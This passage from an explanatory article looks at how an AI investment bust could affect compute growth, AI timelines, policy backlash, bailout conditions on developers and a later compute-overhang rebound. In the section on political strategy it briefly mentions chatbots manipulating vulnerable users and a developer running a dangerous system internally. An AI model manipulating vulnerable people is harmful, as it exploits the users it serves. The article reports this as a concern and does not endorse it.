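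The same reply estimates that a bust might leave the models of 2031 with about a third of the training compute they would otherwise have had. The resulting delay depends on how fast training compute would have been growing by then. It would be about nine months if compute were still growing 4.4-fold a year, as it has since 2010, and more than three years if growth had slowed to 1.4-fold a year.

One reader objected to Mowshowitz that forecasts of early AGI assume developers can keep raising enormous sums for data centers and for skilled people to write training data. The reader argued that in a crisis, investors might refuse even if the spending made economic sense, because backing AI would look irresponsible. Someone else replied that this was plausible but that a government could pay for the work instead. Others fear a loop in which weaker investment leads to weaker models, which drive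 away more investors. Todd points out that past investment has already secured growth in compute, which makes that loop less likely.

Much of the disagreement is about how far away dangerous AI is. Halving chip spending might add only about eight months to the wait for models that can do a month's work, but it would delay later milestones more. Someone who expects dangerous AI in two years has good reason to think a bust would hardly matter, since most of the necessary chips already exist, but someone who expects it in the late 2030s does not. Even a bust that barely changed the date could affect the risk by changing which companies reached the frontier and what laws they faced.

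### What politicians would do

Leicht thinks a bust would do more harm to AI policy than to AI. Experts on advanced AI won officials' trust by correctly predicting that AI would improve faster than most people expected. After a crash, officials would reread old memos and find forecasts that now looked foolish. The experts could explain that they had forecast what AI could do and had never promised investors a profit, but Leicht thinks this would only remind people of the predictions.

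Proposals to prevent catastrophes would lose the most support, because politicians would have to believe in very rapid AI progress to back them. Environmentalists, copyright holders and trade unions would cite the crash as proof that they were right to oppose government support for AI. Leicht fears that politicians could then easily win votes with a crude crackdown. AI companies rely on governments for permits and contracts, so the political reaction could also deepen the bust.

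A bust would popularize a view some critics already hold, that policymakers are wrong to assume AI will transform the economy. Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, complains in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that policymakers of every kind make this assumption. Even those who object to AI's effects on children or the electricity grid do so.

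Ellen would welcome a broad coalition against AI companies, whatever its members' motives. Whether the coalition's laws would reduce the risk from advanced AI depends on what they restricted. A limit on new data centers would reduce the compute available for all uses, including dangerous ones. Rules on chatbots for children would protect children but would not stop a developer from running a dangerous system inside its own company, which Leicht considers one of the most serious risks. Leicht hopes that a crash might at least make policy on advanced AI depend less on how well the latest product does.

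So far, politicians preparing for a crash have concentrated on who should bear the losses. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) announced a resolution from 13 House Democrats on October 29. It opposes rescuing AI companies or their executives and calls for federal help for workers, retirees and poor communities. The resolution would not be binding (Dayen 2026, *House Progressives Throw Down a Marker*). The idea may appeal to both parties, though. Bolt's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, urged Republicans to support it.

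Baker also opposes rescues and argues that bankruptcy would wipe out the shareholders while the useful parts of a company kept operating. That would be fairer to taxpayers, but the government would lose a way of controlling developers. A government that rescues a company can set conditions, as the United States did in 2009 when it made General Motors replace its chief executive. In return for a loan, it could ask a developer to accept outside safety tests or limit its training runs. In an ordinary bankruptcy, a buyer could take over the models and the staff without those conditions. A rescue also has a danger, because a government that owned part of a developer would have a financial interest in its growth.

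After a crash, lawmakers would probably have more freedom to restrict AI companies but less interest in the dangers that safety researchers care about most. Leicht advises those researchers to keep quiet until interest returns. The LessWrong post recommends presenting harm that AI already does, such as chatbots manipulating vulnerable users, as a small-scale version of the larger problem. It also suggests working with people who study AI's present effects on society. The post's advice seems better if AI remains in wide use, because a crash would not discredit warnings about harm that had already happened.

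### Could progress rebound?

Some people fear that a bust would make AI more dangerous later. Chips would sit idle during the slump while researchers kept finding better methods. When money returned, developers could apply those methods to the idle chips all at once, and models might improve so quickly that nobody had time to deal with new dangers. People who study AI risk call this stock of unused computing power a compute overhang.

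Ellen raised a version of this worry in reply to a reader. The surviving research teams would have cheap chips for at least three years and no pressure to release products, so they could explore new designs and might find some that need much less compute and data than today's models. Ellen assumed that researchers would by then have given up on making current designs larger, which had not happened by late 2026. But cheap chips would help with any kind of experiment, so the worry does not depend on that assumption.

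The size of the rebound depends on how much larger training runs could suddenly become. Suppose they stayed the same size for two years, and a developer then gathered enough idle chips for a run ten times as large. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate implies that the resulting model's time horizon would be about 2.8 times as long (10^0.45). At the pace of late 2026, that is a little over five months of progress, much less than the two-year slump would probably have prevented.

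Better methods would add less to the jump than one might expect, because developers would already have used them in the smaller models released during the slump. Methods that save compute mainly in large training runs are an exception, because their full effect would appear only when money returned. That effect might surprise their inventors.

A large rebound also requires idle chips, which means there must be too few customers as well as too little credit. Even then, a developer would need to find enough matching chips in the same place.

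The slump would have to be short as well, since chips last about six years and lose much of their value sooner. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, replacing a set of chips costs 36% of the original price after three years and 13% after six. Idle chips would therefore save returning investors a good deal of money only if the slump were short. Empty buildings with power connections would keep their value for longer, but they would need new chips.

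AI systems that can do research make the rebound argument more worrying, because idle chips could run thousands of them. But if they could speed up progress, developers with cash would want to rent the chips, and the glut would soon end. The most dangerous case is a short slump in which AI becomes good at research while chips are still cheap, and most investors and governments haven't yet noticed.
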